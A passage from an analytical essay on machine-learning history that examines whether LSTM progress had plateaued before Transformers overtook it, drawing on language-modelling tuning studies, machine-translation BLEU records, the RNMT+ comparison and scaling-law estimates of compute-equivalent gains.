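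| LSTM, 4 layers | 60.1 | 58.3 | 74.3 | 67.6 |
| RHN | 63.5 | 62.2 | 79.5 | 75.6 |

Every LSTM beat the RHN of the same size on both datasets. The smallest, with one layer and 10 million weights, also beat the published score of the NAS cell with 54 million. Tuning improved the RHN's score from 65.4 to 62.2 and the best LSTM score from 68.5 to 58.3, so the RHN's published lead of 3.1 points became a deficit of 3.9. The team had not retuned the NAS cell in July. They added it to the comparison in a revision that November and kept their conclusion.

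Melis and colleagues also measured how much scores vary by chance. Retraining with the same settings but different random starting weights changed perplexity on the Penn Treebank by about 0.4. They concluded that a gap of 1.0 is reliable between models tuned in this way. Imperfect settings affected scores more than chance did. Near the best settings they found, most alternatives scored within three points of the best, but the RHN and the NAS cell had each lowered the record by no more than that. On WikiText-2, the one-layer LSTM with 24 million weights scored 76.3 with the best settings for the Penn Treebank and 65.9 with settings tuned for WikiText-2.

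Their LSTM, however, differed from the standard one in having extra connections that skip layers and a cap on the input gate, so that the shares of old memory kept and new material admitted could not total more than 1. With ordinary gates, the four-layer version scored 61.3 instead of 58.3, only 0.9 ahead of the RHN. The paper describes LSTMs as insensitive to such changes, which is hard to reconcile with a difference three times the gap it considers reliable. The main finding still holds, because the small one-layer LSTM did slightly better with ordinary gates (58.9), and the AWD-LSTM reached 57.3 with them a month later.

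The team acknowledged that their set-up may also have suited LSTMs. They thought it more likely that the RHN had gained less because its designers had already tuned it thoroughly, as developers of a new model almost inevitably do. The LSTM and RHN tied at 1.30 bits per character on enwik8, the character-level benchmark, but the team trained them there for only about a tenth as long as the RHN's designers had. The evidence that the LSTM was better is therefore limited to two small word-level datasets. The evidence that the RHN's published lead came from tuning is stronger, because that lead was on Penn Treebank.

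### Earlier searches for a better cell

Two large studies had already suggested in 2015 that changing the LSTM cell improved results little. In *LSTM*, Greff, Srivastava and colleagues (2015) tested eight variants, each differing from the standard cell in one respect, on speech, handwriting and Bach chorales. They trained every cell on every task with 200 random choices of settings, for a total of 5,400 training runs and almost 15 years of processor time.

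No variant was significantly better than the standard LSTM. Removing either the forget gate or the function that limits the size of the output made results significantly worse on all three tasks, while two simplifications made no significant difference. The learning rate alone accounted for more than two thirds of the variation in test scores on each task, so a new cell with a well-chosen learning rate could easily have beaten an LSTM with a poorly chosen one.

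But six of the eight variants only removed something from the LSTM, and a seventh merged two gates. Their failure to improve on it is weak evidence that nobody can build a better design. The study also did not test language modelling.

*An Empirical Exploration of Recurrent Network Architectures* (Jozefowicz, Zaremba and Sutskever, 2015) searched for better cells with a program that kept a list of the 100 best so far, starting with the LSTM and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler cell from 2014. The program repeatedly picked a cell from the list and either tested it with more settings or made a random change to it, such as replacing a multiplication with an addition. Each new cell first had to learn to repeat five symbols in order. If it passed, the program tried it on arithmetic, artificial XML code and the Penn Treebank. In total, the program tried 230,000 combinations of cell and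 settings, covering 10,000 cells, of which 1,000 passed the first test.

The search found cells that beat the LSTM on all three tasks, but the best all-round cell beat the GRU only by a small margin. When the team added dropout, which had required too much computation to use during the search, a variant of the LSTM did best. The GRU had done better than the LSTM on nearly every task except language modelling, mostly because of the starting value of the LSTM's forget gate. With the usual small starting weights, that value is about 0.5, so an untrained LSTM loses half its memory at each step and has 0.1 per cent left after ten steps. Adding 1 inside the gate's formula raises the starting value to 0.73, which leaves about 4 per cent after ten steps, and the LSTM then nearly matched the GRU. Gers and colleagues had recommended a similar fix in 2000, but Jozefowicz and colleagues found that many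 practitioners did not know about it.

Each candidate cell in this search received only its own previous state and the current input, and the random changes altered only how the cell used them. Attention needs access to all earlier positions, so the search could not have produced it. For a forecaster, a thorough search of this kind can show that variants of the dominant architecture offer little improvement, but not whether a very different architecture would do better.

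### Better scores without a better architecture

A benchmark record can keep improving after the architecture has stopped improving. The AWD-LSTM lowered the Penn Treebank record by 21 points from its 2014 level with a cell whose gates were older than the benchmark's neural results. The record showed rapid progress in recurrent networks even though new cells brought hardly any benefit under equal tuning, so whether the networks seem to have plateaued depends on which measure is used.

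To get the second plot, a forecaster has to give the old and new designs the same tuning budget. Suppose that an LSTM's perplexity is equally likely to fall anywhere between 60 and 62, depending on which reasonable settings a team tries, and that a new cell is exactly as good. (These numbers are invented.) The best of *n* random tries then averages

60 + 2 / (*n* + 1)

Suppose the LSTM and a new cell are equally good, and tuning can change either one's score within a spread of two points. If the LSTM's score comes from an old paper whose team tried one combination of settings, it will average 61.0. If the new cell's inventors try 20 combinations, their best score will average 60.1, and they will publish a gain of almost a point. If both cells got 20 tries, the expected gain would be zero.

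Averaging several runs with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's starting weights, reduces the effect of luck on a comparison. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, two equally good models will differ by a point or more in about 8 per cent of comparisons that use one run each. If each model's score is the average of five runs, they will almost never differ by that much.

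A gain should also carry over to a second dataset. With 24 million weights, the four-layer LSTM of Melis and colleagues beat their one-layer version by 1.2 points on the Penn Treebank, more than their threshold for a reliable gap, but was 1.7 points worse on WikiText-2.

The mixture of softmaxes, the last entry in the Penn Treebank series, does better on these tests. A language model usually summarises the text so far in a vector *h* of a few hundred numbers and scores each possible next word by multiplying *h* with that word's own vector. With 400 numbers in *h*, the table of scores for all contexts and all 10,000 words can have a rank of at most 400, meaning that every row is a combination of the same 400 patterns. Yang and colleagues argued that language varies more than this allows. They had the network compute 15 probability distributions and average them with weights that depend on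 the context:

P(word | context) = Σₖ *π*ₖ softmaxₖ(word)

Here *π*ₖ is the weight of the *k*-th distribution. Averaging after the softmax removes the limit, and the measured rank rose from 400 to 9,981.

With each model on its own settings, and without the final fine-tuning step, the new output layer lowered perplexity from 58.95 to 55.97 on the Penn Treebank and from 65.40 to 63.33 on WikiText-2. On a dataset of a billion words, where overfitting is unlikely, it lowered perplexity from 42.8 to 37.1 with slightly fewer weights and no tuning. As the theory predicts, it brought no benefit in character-level modelling, where there are too few symbols for the limit to matter. Training with the new layer took two to three times as long.

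This comparison relied on hand tuning for both models, so it was less strict than the one between the LSTM and the RHN. Yang and colleagues also trained the ordinary AWD-LSTM with the settings they had chosen for their own model, and it scored 74.86, 16 points worse than with its own settings. They took this to rule out settings as the main source of their gain, but it is better evidence of how badly a model can do with settings chosen for another. The gain on three datasets is more convincing.

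The mixture of softmaxes was probably a real architectural improvement, but it changed the output layer, and Transformers have the same kind of output layer. A real gain in the LSTM's record could therefore come from a change that was not specific to recurrent models.

### What a forecaster could have known in July 2017

By July 2017, a month after the Transformer paper, these studies gave good reason to expect little from new recurrent cells. The LSTM dates from 1997 and its forget gate from 2000, and no variant in the fair comparisons had clearly improved on that design in language modelling. (Researchers later found much the same for most modifications of the Transformer.) Jones's description of the period as a series of small permutations fits the cells well. If anything, it overstates the progress, since some of the published gains did not come from changes in architecture.

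This plateau had lasted too long to be a useful warning, though. It was almost as visible in 2015, when the two large searches came out, and by the same standard it began around 2000, before LSTMs were the usual choice for language modelling. Plateaus in cell design were therefore about as common in years without an overtaking as in the years just before one, so the likelihood ratio is near 1.

Forecasters could not have taken a warning from the benchmark record either, because it was still falling fast. The record perplexity fell 13 per cent, from 62.4 at the end of 2016 to 54.4 in November 2017, and reached 47.7 with dynamic evaluation. *Assessing Language Models with Scaling Properties* (Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2018) points out that nobody can work out the lowest possible perplexity for a dataset, so forecasters also could not tell how much further the record could fall.

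The Penn Treebank was also a poor benchmark for finding a successor. It had under a million words of training text, so results depended mostly on how well teams prevented overfitting. An architecture whose main advantage was faster training on much more text would have benefited little from that advantage on such a small dataset.

A careful reader who had learned this lesson about tuning might even have underrated the Transformer. Vaswani and colleagues had compared their model with other teams' published translation scores, and the same kind of comparison had made the RHN look better than the LSTM. It was sensible in July 2017 to discount new architectures for that reason, though doing so would have been right for the RHN and wrong for the Transformer.

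## Machine translation, 2014 to 2018

Google researchers designed the Transformer for machine translation. When it beat recurrent networks at this task in June 2017, those networks had held the record for less than three years and were still improving quickly. This is evidence that small gains do not reliably come before a change of architecture.

### The tests and their scoring

Most translation researchers in this period tested their systems on two sets of news sentences from the 2014 round of WMT, a yearly translation contest. One was English–French, with 36 million sentence pairs for training, and the other was English–German, with 4.5 million. BLEU, the usual score, measures how many of the short word sequences in a machine's translation also occur in a human reference translation, with a penalty for translations that are too short. It runs from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

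BLEU scores from different papers are only roughly comparable. *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) reports that the same French translations scored 37.0 with one scoring script and 35.8 on the contest's website. Some gains in BLEU also don't show up in human ratings. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster and colleagues, 2016), training the system to maximise BLEU raised its French score from 40.35 to 41.16, but human raters gave the translations 4.46 out of 6 before this training and 4.44 after. The raters saw only 500 sentences, so they could have missed a small improvement.

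### How recurrent networks took the lead

Statistical systems had dominated translation for decades. The usual kind, called phrase-based, splits a sentence into short phrases, looks up translations for each in a table and assembles the most probable combination. The best of these scored 37.0 in French and 20.7 in German.

Recurrent networks started as a component of statistical translation systems. *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014) used one to score the entries in the phrase table. Three months later, Sutskever and colleagues used LSTMs for the whole translation. One network, the encoder, reads the sentence and compresses it into 8,000 numbers, and a second, the decoder, writes the translation from those numbers one word at a time. A single model scored 30.6 on English-to-French translation, and an ensemble of five, which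 combines the predictions of separately trained models, scored 34.8. Feeding in the English sentence backwards accounted for more than four points of the single model's score. It put the first English words next to the first French ones, which made their connection easier to learn.

In the same month, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, argued that encoding a whole sentence as a fixed-length list of numbers limited translation quality. Their encoder kept a separate list for every source word, and the decoder took a weighted average of these lists at each step. To translate "European Economic Area", it gave most weight to "Area" when writing "zone", then moved back to "Economic" and "European". The Transformer later used this mechanism, called attention, throughout. Attention raised the French score from 17.8 to 26.8,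 and longer training raised it to 28.5. Quality dropped sharply on longer sentences without attention, but the better of the two models with attention showed no decline even at 50 words or more.

Early neural translation systems could output only the most common words and used a placeholder for the rest. Luong, Sutskever and colleagues (2014), in *Addressing the Rare Word Problem in Neural Machine Translation*, trained their networks to record which source word each placeholder stood for, so that it could be translated afterwards with a dictionary. In October 2014, their ensemble of eight LSTMs scored 37.5 BLEU and became the first neural system to beat the winner of a WMT 2014 task.

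The table continues the series to June 2017. Some scores come from later comparisons by Wu and colleagues and in *Convolutional Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Gehring, Auli and colleagues, 2017).

| Date | System | French, single model | French, ensemble | German, single model | German, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Best phrase-based system | 37.0 | – | 20.7 | – |
| September 2014 | LSTM | 30.6 | 34.8 | – | – |
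| September 2014 | Recurrent network with attention | 28.5 | – | – | – |
| October 2014 | LSTM with rare-word dictionary | 33.1 | 37.5 | – | – |
| August 2015 | LSTM with attention | – | – | 20.9 | 23.0 |
| June 2016 | Deep LSTM with attention | 39.2 | 40.4 | 20.6 | – |
| September 2016 | Google's production LSTM | 39.9 | 41.2 | 24.6 | 26.3 |
| January 2017 | LSTM with mixture of experts | 40.6 | – | 26.0 | – |
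| May 2017 | Convolutional network | 40.5 | 41.6 | 25.2 | 26.4 |
| June 2017 | Transformer, base | 38.1 | – | 27.3 | – |
| June 2017 | Transformer, big | 41.8 | – | 28.4 | – |

Recurrent networks overtook phrase-based systems in French translation in October 2014 if ensembles count, or in June 2016 if only single models count. In June 2016, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2016) reported a score of 37.7, before any treatment of rare words, in *Deep Recurrent Models with Fast-Forward Connections for Neural Machine Translation*. Google described its production system that September, and the Transformer paper came out only nine months later. Published scores on a test from 2014 cannot show whether phrase-based systems had stopped improving before neural ones caught up, so this earlier change provides little evidence about plateaus.

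### The incumbent's pace and the Transformer's step

Scores from the best single recurrent models show most clearly how fast the architecture was improving, because an ensemble's score also depends on how many models a team has the compute to train.

| | English–French | English–German |
|---|---|---|
| Early recurrent score | 30.6 (September 2014) | 20.9 (August 2015) |
| Best recurrent score before the Transformer | 40.6 (January 2017) | 26.0 (January 2017) |
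| Average gain per year | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Transformer's step above the best recurrent score | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| Step in months of earlier progress | 3.5 | 8 |

Scores did not plateau in either language before the new architecture overtook the old one. In German, progress was speeding up, with a gain of 1.4 points in the four months to January 2017. In French it was slowing, but the record still rose by 1.4 points in the seven months to January 2017, a rate of more than two points a year.

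The Transformer's scores were also close to what the earlier progress of recurrent networks would have predicted. Five months passed between the last recurrent record and the Transformer paper. At the average rates in the table, recurrent networks would have reached about 42.3 in French and 27.5 in German by then. The Transformer scored 0.5 points lower than that in French and 0.9 higher in German. The French estimate is sensitive to its starting point, because the first LSTM was trained on only a third of the data and had no treatment for rare words. Starting from the October 2014 score of 33.1 gives a rate of 3.3 points a year and an expected score of 41.9, while using only the last seven months of recurrent results gives 41.5. The Transformer's gain in French may also have been smaller, since "Attention Is All You Need" gives its score as 41.8 in the abstract and results table but 41.0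 in the text.

On the character-level benchmark enwik8, by contrast, the Transformer's lead was thirteen times as large as the gains Jones remembers. The same change of architecture can therefore look like a break or a continuation, depending on the benchmark. For the likelihood ratio, translation counts as an overtaking without a plateau. It should not be counted separately from the overtaking in language modelling, however, because the same challenger replaced the same incumbent in both.

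Translation came closest to a plateau earlier. In the comparison by Wu and colleagues, no French ensemble beat the 37.5 of October 2014 until June 2016, when Zhou and colleagues reached 40.4. Their model was still recurrent, an LSTM 16 layers deep that they trained by adding connections that carry information directly between layers. Someone who looked only at French in the spring of 2016, before that result, might have wrongly concluded that recurrent translators were near their limit.

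Nearly all the recurrent gains came from changes around the LSTM cell, not to the cell itself. Besides attention and depth, these included word pieces, common fragments from which Google's system builds rare words, and mixtures of experts. In *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017), a mixture of experts is a layer of up to 2,048 small networks, only a few of which process any given word, so the model can have 8.7 billion weights while using only modest computation. Translation researchers found these large improvements in the same years that studies of language modelling found almost no benefit from new cells. A forecaster who took the lack of better cells as evidence that recurrent networks had little room left to improve would have been wrong about translation.

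The gains from attention did not clearly point to a successor. Attention added almost nine BLEU points for Bahdanau and colleagues in 2014. For translation into German, *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) reports a gain of 2.8 points from a first version of attention and another 0.9 from a second. For translation into French, Zhou and colleagues scored 36.3 without attention and 37.7 with it in 2016. These models and languages differ too much to form a trend, but extrapolating from the results would have suggested that attention would matter less as LSTMs grew deeper. Instead, the Transformer, introduced in 2017, relied on attention and used no LSTMs.

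### Training cost

The architectures differed much more in training computation than in BLEU. Vaswani and colleagues estimated the computation for each model by multiplying its training time, the number of processors, and the speed each processor can sustain. The figures below are in units of 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations.

| Single model | German | French | Hardware for French |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's production LSTM | 23 | 140 | 96 processors, 6 days |
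| LSTM with mixture of experts | 20 | 120 | 64 processors, 6 days |
| Convolutional network | 9.6 | 150 | 8 processors, 37 days |
| Transformer, base | 3.3 | 3.3 | 8 processors, 12 hours |
| Transformer, big | 23 | 23 | 8 processors, 3.5 days |

In French, the big Transformer beat every earlier single model with less than a quarter of the computation. In German, it used as much computation as Google's LSTM. The base model beat all earlier German systems, including ensembles, with about a third of the computation used by the least demanding single model among them, but it did worse than several LSTMs in French. The advantage varied with the language and the size of the model, and forum writers still dispute how large a speed-up these scores imply. The computation estimates also count a processor's whole capacity, even when part of it is idle, which is fair as a measure of expense but overstates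 the arithmetic that recurrent networks needed.

The amount of computation recurrent translators needed was a known problem before June 2017. Wu and colleagues open their paper by calling neural translation computationally expensive, "sometimes prohibitively so" for large models, and they designed their network to suit the hardware. An encoder layer that reads a sentence in both directions gives each word context from both sides, but it must finish both passes before the next layer can start. Wu and colleagues therefore made only one of the eight encoder layers bidirectional, so that processors handling different layers could work at the same time.

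In May 2017, Gehring and colleagues published a convolutional network that can process all the words of a training sentence at once, as the Transformer does. Each layer computes a position from a small window of neighbouring positions, often three wide, and stacking layers lets the network use more distant words. It translated about nine times as fast as Google's LSTM, on a processor about half as powerful. Its single models matched the best LSTM in French and trailed it in German, but its ensembles set records in both languages.

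In May 2017, someone who tracked how much compute training took could reasonably have predicted that a network without recurrence would soon take over. They would probably have expected it to be convolutional, since a convolutional network had just set the record, which it would hold for a month.

### An LSTM with the Transformer's techniques

The Transformer's designers dropped recurrence and also used a particular set of training methods, so a comparison with older LSTMs cannot separate the two effects. In *The Best of Both Worlds* (2018), Chen, Firat and colleagues at Google tried to separate them ten months later. The colleagues included Jones and Niki Parmar, two of the Transformer's inventors.

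They started from Google's production LSTM and built a new version called RNMT+. The main techniques they applied to it were these:

- Multi-head attention, as in the Transformer, gives RNMT+ four attention operations side by side where the older system had one.
- Layer normalisation rescales the numbers inside each LSTM cell to keep them in a stable range.
- Label smoothing trains the network to leave a tenth of the probability spread over the whole vocabulary, which discourages overconfidence.
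- Synchronous training makes all copies of the model combine their corrections before each update. In the older system, each copy had updated the shared weights whenever it was ready.

The team also made all six encoder layers process text in both directions, which the older system's designers had avoided for speed. To make up for the slower steps, they trained more copies of the model in parallel.

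They trained the rival architectures in the same software on the same prepared data, but used the published scores for Google's older LSTM. Each new score is the average of 21 consecutive measurements late in training. The processor-hours below are their training times multiplied by the number of processors.

| Model | French | German | Processor-hours, French | Processor-hours, German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
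| Google's production LSTM | 38.95 | 24.67 | – | – |
| Convolutional network | 39.49 | 25.01 | 14,016 | 640 |
| Transformer, base | 39.43 | 27.26 | 1,440 | 272 |
| Transformer, big | 40.73 | 27.94 | 1,920 | 768 |
| RNMT+ | 41.00 | 28.49 | 3,840 | 1,280 |

The big Transformer's scores are lower here than in the original paper because Chen and colleagues did not average the weights from several points in training or tidy the output, and they used a different scoring script. Tidying alone would have added about 0.6. The 41.00 for RNMT+ is therefore not comparable with the Transformer's published 41.8.

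On equal terms, the recurrent model, RNMT+, scored slightly higher than the Transformer. RNMT+ improved on Google's LSTM by 3.8 points in German and 2.1 in French, while the big Transformer had improved on it by 3.3 and 1.8. If we count RNMT+ as simply an LSTM with better methods, dropping recurrence accounts for none of the Transformer's gain in translation quality.

That conclusion is a little too strong. The French lead of 0.27 is small, and Chen and colleagues report fluctuations only within one training run, which don't show how much a second run would differ. RNMT+ may also have been tuned more carefully than its rivals, although a team that included two of the Transformer's inventors seems unlikely to have neglected it. Multi-head attention is also part of an architecture, so the Transformer's designers deserve credit for it even when it works in an LSTM.

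The other three techniques (layer normalisation, label smoothing and synchronous training) date from 2016 or before, though the learning-rate schedule that kept synchronous training stable drew on work from 2017. Much of what separated RNMT+ from Google's LSTM was available before the Transformer appeared, so the incumbent had more room to improve than its record showed. Firms in older industries have also improved an incumbent technology once a challenger threatened it.

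To see how much each technique mattered, Chen and colleagues removed them one at a time and retrained both models on French.

| Technique removed | BLEU points lost by RNMT+ | BLEU points lost by the big Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous training | 1.32 | training failed |
| Label smoothing | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| Multi-head attention | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| Layer normalisation | training failed | training failed |

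The three measurable losses from removing techniques from RNMT+ add up to 2.55 points, more than its whole lead of 2.05 over the older LSTM. The techniques must therefore depend on one another, and the gain can't be divided neatly among them. The Transformer needed them at least as much. It lost half of its lead over Google's LSTM when it had a single attention head instead of several, and it did not train at all if either layer normalisation or synchronous training was removed. A team that tried attention without recurrence but lacked these methods might well have concluded that the idea did not work.

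RNMT+ trained more slowly than the Transformer. The two had almost the same number of weights, and RNMT+ needed about 10 per cent fewer operations per sentence, but each processor handled only 30 training examples a second with RNMT+, compared with 50 with the big Transformer. By those figures, a processor did little more than half as much useful arithmetic per second on the recurrent model. Chen and colleagues kept the training time down by using 32 processors instead of 16. A company with plenty of hardware could accept this for a translation system, but the disadvantage would grow as models and datasets grew. The new architecture's contribution to translation was mostly this more efficient use of hardware.

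### Mixing encoders and decoders

A translator's encoder and decoder do not have to share an architecture, so Chen and colleagues tried all four combinations on French.

| Encoder | Decoder | French |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Transformer | 40.73 |
| RNMT+ | RNMT+ | 41.00 |
| Transformer | RNMT+ | 41.12 |
| RNMT+ | Transformer | 39.92 |

The recurrent decoder outscored the Transformer decoder by 0.39 points with a Transformer encoder and by 1.08 with a recurrent one. Chen and colleagues concluded that carrying a memory forward helps when writing a sentence, and that the Transformer was the better encoder. The evidence for the second conclusion is weaker. The Transformer encoder's advantage was 0.81 points with a Transformer decoder but only 0.12 with the recurrent one, and the score fluctuated by more than 0.12 during training.

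Hybrid models then combined recurrent and self-attention layers in the encoder and kept the recurrent decoder. One stacked four Transformer layers on top of a pretrained RNMT+ encoder and scored 41.67 BLEU in French and 28.62 in German. Another ran two encoders side by side and joined their outputs, scoring 41.66 and 28.84. These models were larger than both RNMT+ and the Transformer, and the first also had extra training, so their lead of up to 0.7 points over RNMT+ does not prove that mixing is better when model size and training are equal. Still, in April 2018 the best results in the comparison came from models with both recurrence and self-attention, and few people would have guessed from BLEU scores alone that the field would soon drop recurrence.

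Some researchers kept improving recurrent translators. *Simplifying Neural Machine Translation with Addition-Subtraction Twin-Gated Recurrent Networks* (2018) reports a score of 38.59 in French after training on a third of the data, and presents this as better than the base Transformer's published 38.1. However, the Transformer's score came from 12 hours of training, and the same model had reached 39.43 when Chen and colleagues trained it for longer. By October 2019, *MLPerf Training Benchmark*, which describes a standard set of speed tests for AI hardware, included Google's LSTM as its only recurrent network. The benchmark's designers acknowledged that the Transformer was more accurate, but kept the LSTM to represent recurrent applications in general.

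### What researchers expected in 2017

Many language researchers did not expect the Transformer to matter much. Quanta Magazine interviewed 19 current and former members of the field for a 2025 oral history. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University recalled hearing Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the Transformer's inventors, present it at a Google workshop in New York. He stressed that its design used no insights about language, and she remembers the audience concluding, "This is all just hacks." R. Thomas McCoy, now at Yale, was on a research team that summer that considered looking into Transformers but decided they were "clearly just a flash in the pan". Christopher Potts of Stanford said that the paper had passed him by, and that he doubts anyone could have told from it what effect it would have.

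Ray Mooney of the University of Texas at Austin discussed the paper with his reading group. He found it interesting but not an immediate breakthrough, and he still considers the Transformer conceptually the wrong model of language. His student Nazneen Rajani, who was at the meeting, recalls that the paper seemed "like a turning point" to her and others. She suspects Mooney was unimpressed because attention had been around for a while.

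People who know the outcome may remember their doubts or foresight as stronger than they were, and 19 people are a small sample of a large field. The sceptics' reasons are still informative. They objected that the model ignored linguistics, that attention was old, or that the model looked like a passing fashion. Neither they nor Rajani mention how fast recurrent networks were improving. The scores also made the doubts understandable, since the field had come to expect a good paper with a gain of one or two BLEU points every few months.

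Opinion changed after Google released BERT in October 2018. BERT was a Transformer trained on large amounts of text, and other researchers could adapt it to their own tasks. It broke records on many language benchmarks, and Julian Michael, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, recalls that "so many projects were dropped on the floor". For most of these researchers, the Transformer took over more than a year after its first win in translation, and on different tasks.

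Many researchers still expected the Transformer to level off. Sam Bowman, who checked results submitted to a benchmark leaderboard at the time, remembers a common assumption that Transformers would not get much better than BERT without new breakthroughs. He noticed that more and more of the improvements came from applying old or simple ideas at a larger scale. In June 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, a Transformer more than 100 times as large as its predecessor and much more capable.

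## LSTMs and Transformers compared at equal computing power

A benchmark record gives one score for one model, which may have had far more training than the model it beat, so it can't show whether a new architecture would keep its lead if both had the same computing power, or whether the lead would grow with more. To find out, researchers train both architectures at a range of sizes and compare their performance curves. These comparisons suggest that the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was modest in small experiments and greater in larger ones. Estimates of that advantage still range from about 7 to 77, and people disagree about whether the switch to Transformers interrupted the earlier trend.

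### Scaling laws and the compute-equivalent gain

A language model's loss usually falls in a regular way as its developers spend more computation on training. A scaling law is a curve fitted to that relation, and a common form is

*L* = *E* + (*C*₀ / *C*)ᵃ

*L* is the loss in nats per token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. *C* is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. *E* is the irreducible loss, which comes from the unpredictability of the text. The last term is the excess loss. It equals 1 when *C* equals *C*₀, and the exponent *a* sets how fast it shrinks as *C* grows. Ten times as much computation leaves 86 per cent of the excess loss if *a* is 0.067, and 81 per cent if *a* is 0.093.

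Differences in loss are hard to compare because a drop of 0.1 nats may take far more compute for a large model than for a small one. The compute-equivalent gain expresses the difference in operations instead. If an LSTM needs *C* training operations to reach a certain loss and a Transformer needs *C*/*f*, the gain is *f*. Earlier studies mostly treated *f* as a single number. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) treat it as a function of *C*, so the gain may vary with the compute budget.

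Whether it does depends on the exponents. Setting the excess losses of the two architectures equal and solving for *f* gives

*f*(*C*) = *k* × *C*^(1 − *a*₁/*a*₂)

where *a*₁ is the LSTM's exponent, *a*₂ is the Transformer's and *k* is a constant. If the exponents are equal, the power of *C* is zero and the gain is the same at every size. If the Transformer's exponent is larger, the gain grows with *C* without limit.

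Gundlach and colleagues measured exponents of 0.067 for an LSTM and 0.093 for a modern Transformer, with an irreducible loss of 1.9. These exponents give *C* a power of 0.28, so each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the gain by about 1.9. The table gives the remaining results, calculated from their rounded curves.

| Operations for each network | LSTM loss | Transformer loss | Difference | Compute-equivalent gain |
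|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 5.26 | 4.70 | 0.56 | 7 |
| 10¹⁸ | 4.37 | 3.73 | 0.64 | 26 |
| 10²⁰ | 3.71 | 3.09 | 0.62 | 93 |
| 10²² | 3.23 | 2.68 | 0.56 | 339 |

At 10¹⁶ operations, an LSTM needs seven times as much computation to match a Transformer. If the curves hold as far as 10²² operations, that multiple becomes almost fifty times higher, and a comparison made only at 10¹⁶ would greatly underestimate the Transformer's advantage at the larger scale.

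The difference in loss, meanwhile, stays at about 0.6 nats, so someone who followed only the scores would see no sign that the LSTM was becoming impractical to scale. The LSTM's curve flattens as it falls, so making up the same 0.6 nats takes a larger multiple of computation each time.

Extended to lower computing power, the two curves meet near 10¹³ operations, below which the LSTM would be the better choice. The measurements do not go that low, but Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, mention earlier work in which LSTMs and convolutional networks were more efficient than Transformers at small scale.

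### Early measurements of the slope

*Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017) reported regular scaling curves for LSTM language models half a year after the Transformer appeared. Gundlach and colleagues count it among the studies that found little difference in scaling exponents between architectures. But Hestness and colleagues did not cite the Transformer paper, so their finding can't have covered the change from LSTMs to Transformers. A reader in early 2018 could reasonably have concluded that a new architecture shifts the curve up or down without changing its slope, which would have been wrong for Transformers.

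*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) compared LSTMs with Transformers. The LSTMs also improved with size, but fell further behind as the models and contexts grew. The effect of context agrees with the character-level results of Al-Rfou and colleagues, in which nearly all of the Transformer's lead came from using text more than 64 characters back.

Speech recognition gave a similar result. In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models*, Droppo and Elibol (2021) measured exponents of 0.167 for LSTMs and 0.197 for Transformers. By the formula above, a tenfold increase in computation would multiply the Transformer's gain by 1.4, a smaller increase than in language. However, the best losses in that study were around 0.32, so close to the estimated floor of 0.30 that it is hard to distinguish a good architecture from a very good one.

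### An estimate from published models

Ho and colleagues collected published results from 2012 to 2023 on the Penn Treebank and two sets of Wikipedia text, rather than training pairs of networks. With 25 evaluations of their own, they had 231 models of known size, amount of training text, date and perplexity. They fitted a scaling law to these models, with an extra term for the date that makes each weight and each word of training text count for a little more every year. They found that the computation needed to reach a given perplexity had halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 14 months.

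To isolate the Transformer's effect, the team let the fitted loss of all 103 Transformers in the data be lower than that of the other models by a constant proportion, which they estimated at 4.6 per cent. In this fit, doubling the computation lowers the loss by less than 2 per cent, so a 4.6 per cent reduction has the same effect as almost three doublings. The team estimates the compute-equivalent gain at a factor of 7.2, with a 95 per cent interval of 3.3 to 45.7.

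They compare this sevenfold gain with total progress in training methods over nine years, which they estimate at a factor of about 20,000. Because gains multiply, the Transformer's share is the ratio of the logarithms, log 7 / log 20,000, or about 20 per cent. With the computing power needed halving every eight months, a sevenfold gain equals nearly two years of ordinary progress.

This design treats the gain as a constant proportion and gives both kinds of network the same exponents, so the fit can barely represent a gain that grows with size. Ho and colleagues report a gain of 6.6 at 10²² operations and 7.2 at 10²⁵, an increase of 9 per cent for a thousandfold increase in computation. With the exponents of Gundlach and colleagues, the same increase in computation would multiply the gain by seven. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the exponents could vary, and these predicted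 held-out results nearly as well as the main version. The published results are evidently too noisy to show whether the slope changed.

The date term probably lowers the estimate too. If better methods arrive every year and the Transformer is one of them, the fit can attribute part of the Transformer's effect to the date. The estimate also compares Transformers with other networks of the same year, including recurrent ones from after 2017 that had benefited from later improvements in training. The 7.2 figure therefore measures only how much better a Transformer did than another network of the same date, size and amount of training text.

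Ho and colleagues attributed 79 per cent of the improvement from a 2016 LSTM to a 2018 Transformer to the larger network and 21 per cent to better methods. They add that the Transformer may have made it easier to use large amounts of computation. If so, part of the 79 per cent is also due to the architecture, and an estimate at equal size can't capture it.

### An experiment with matched networks

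Gundlach and colleagues trained their own LSTMs, with 1.6 to 20.5 million weights, and Transformers, with 1.6 to 29 million. All of them learned from the same web text, divided into tokens in the same way, with 40 tokens per weight. For each architecture, the team tested eight learning rates at each of eleven model sizes, then fitted a curve to the best rates and used it to choose the rate for every run. They fitted the scaling laws to the lowest loss each architecture reached at each level of computation from 10¹⁶ operations upwards.

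The LSTM was meant to represent good practice before the Transformer, and most of its settings, though not dropout, came from the Penn Treebank study by Melis and colleagues. In a test on a small LSTM, the recommended dropout gave a loss of 6.5, against 5.9 without it. Dropout had helped a lot on the Penn Treebank, but with plenty of text there is little overfitting to prevent, and it raised this small LSTM's loss by about as much as the whole difference in loss between the architectures at 10¹⁶ operations.

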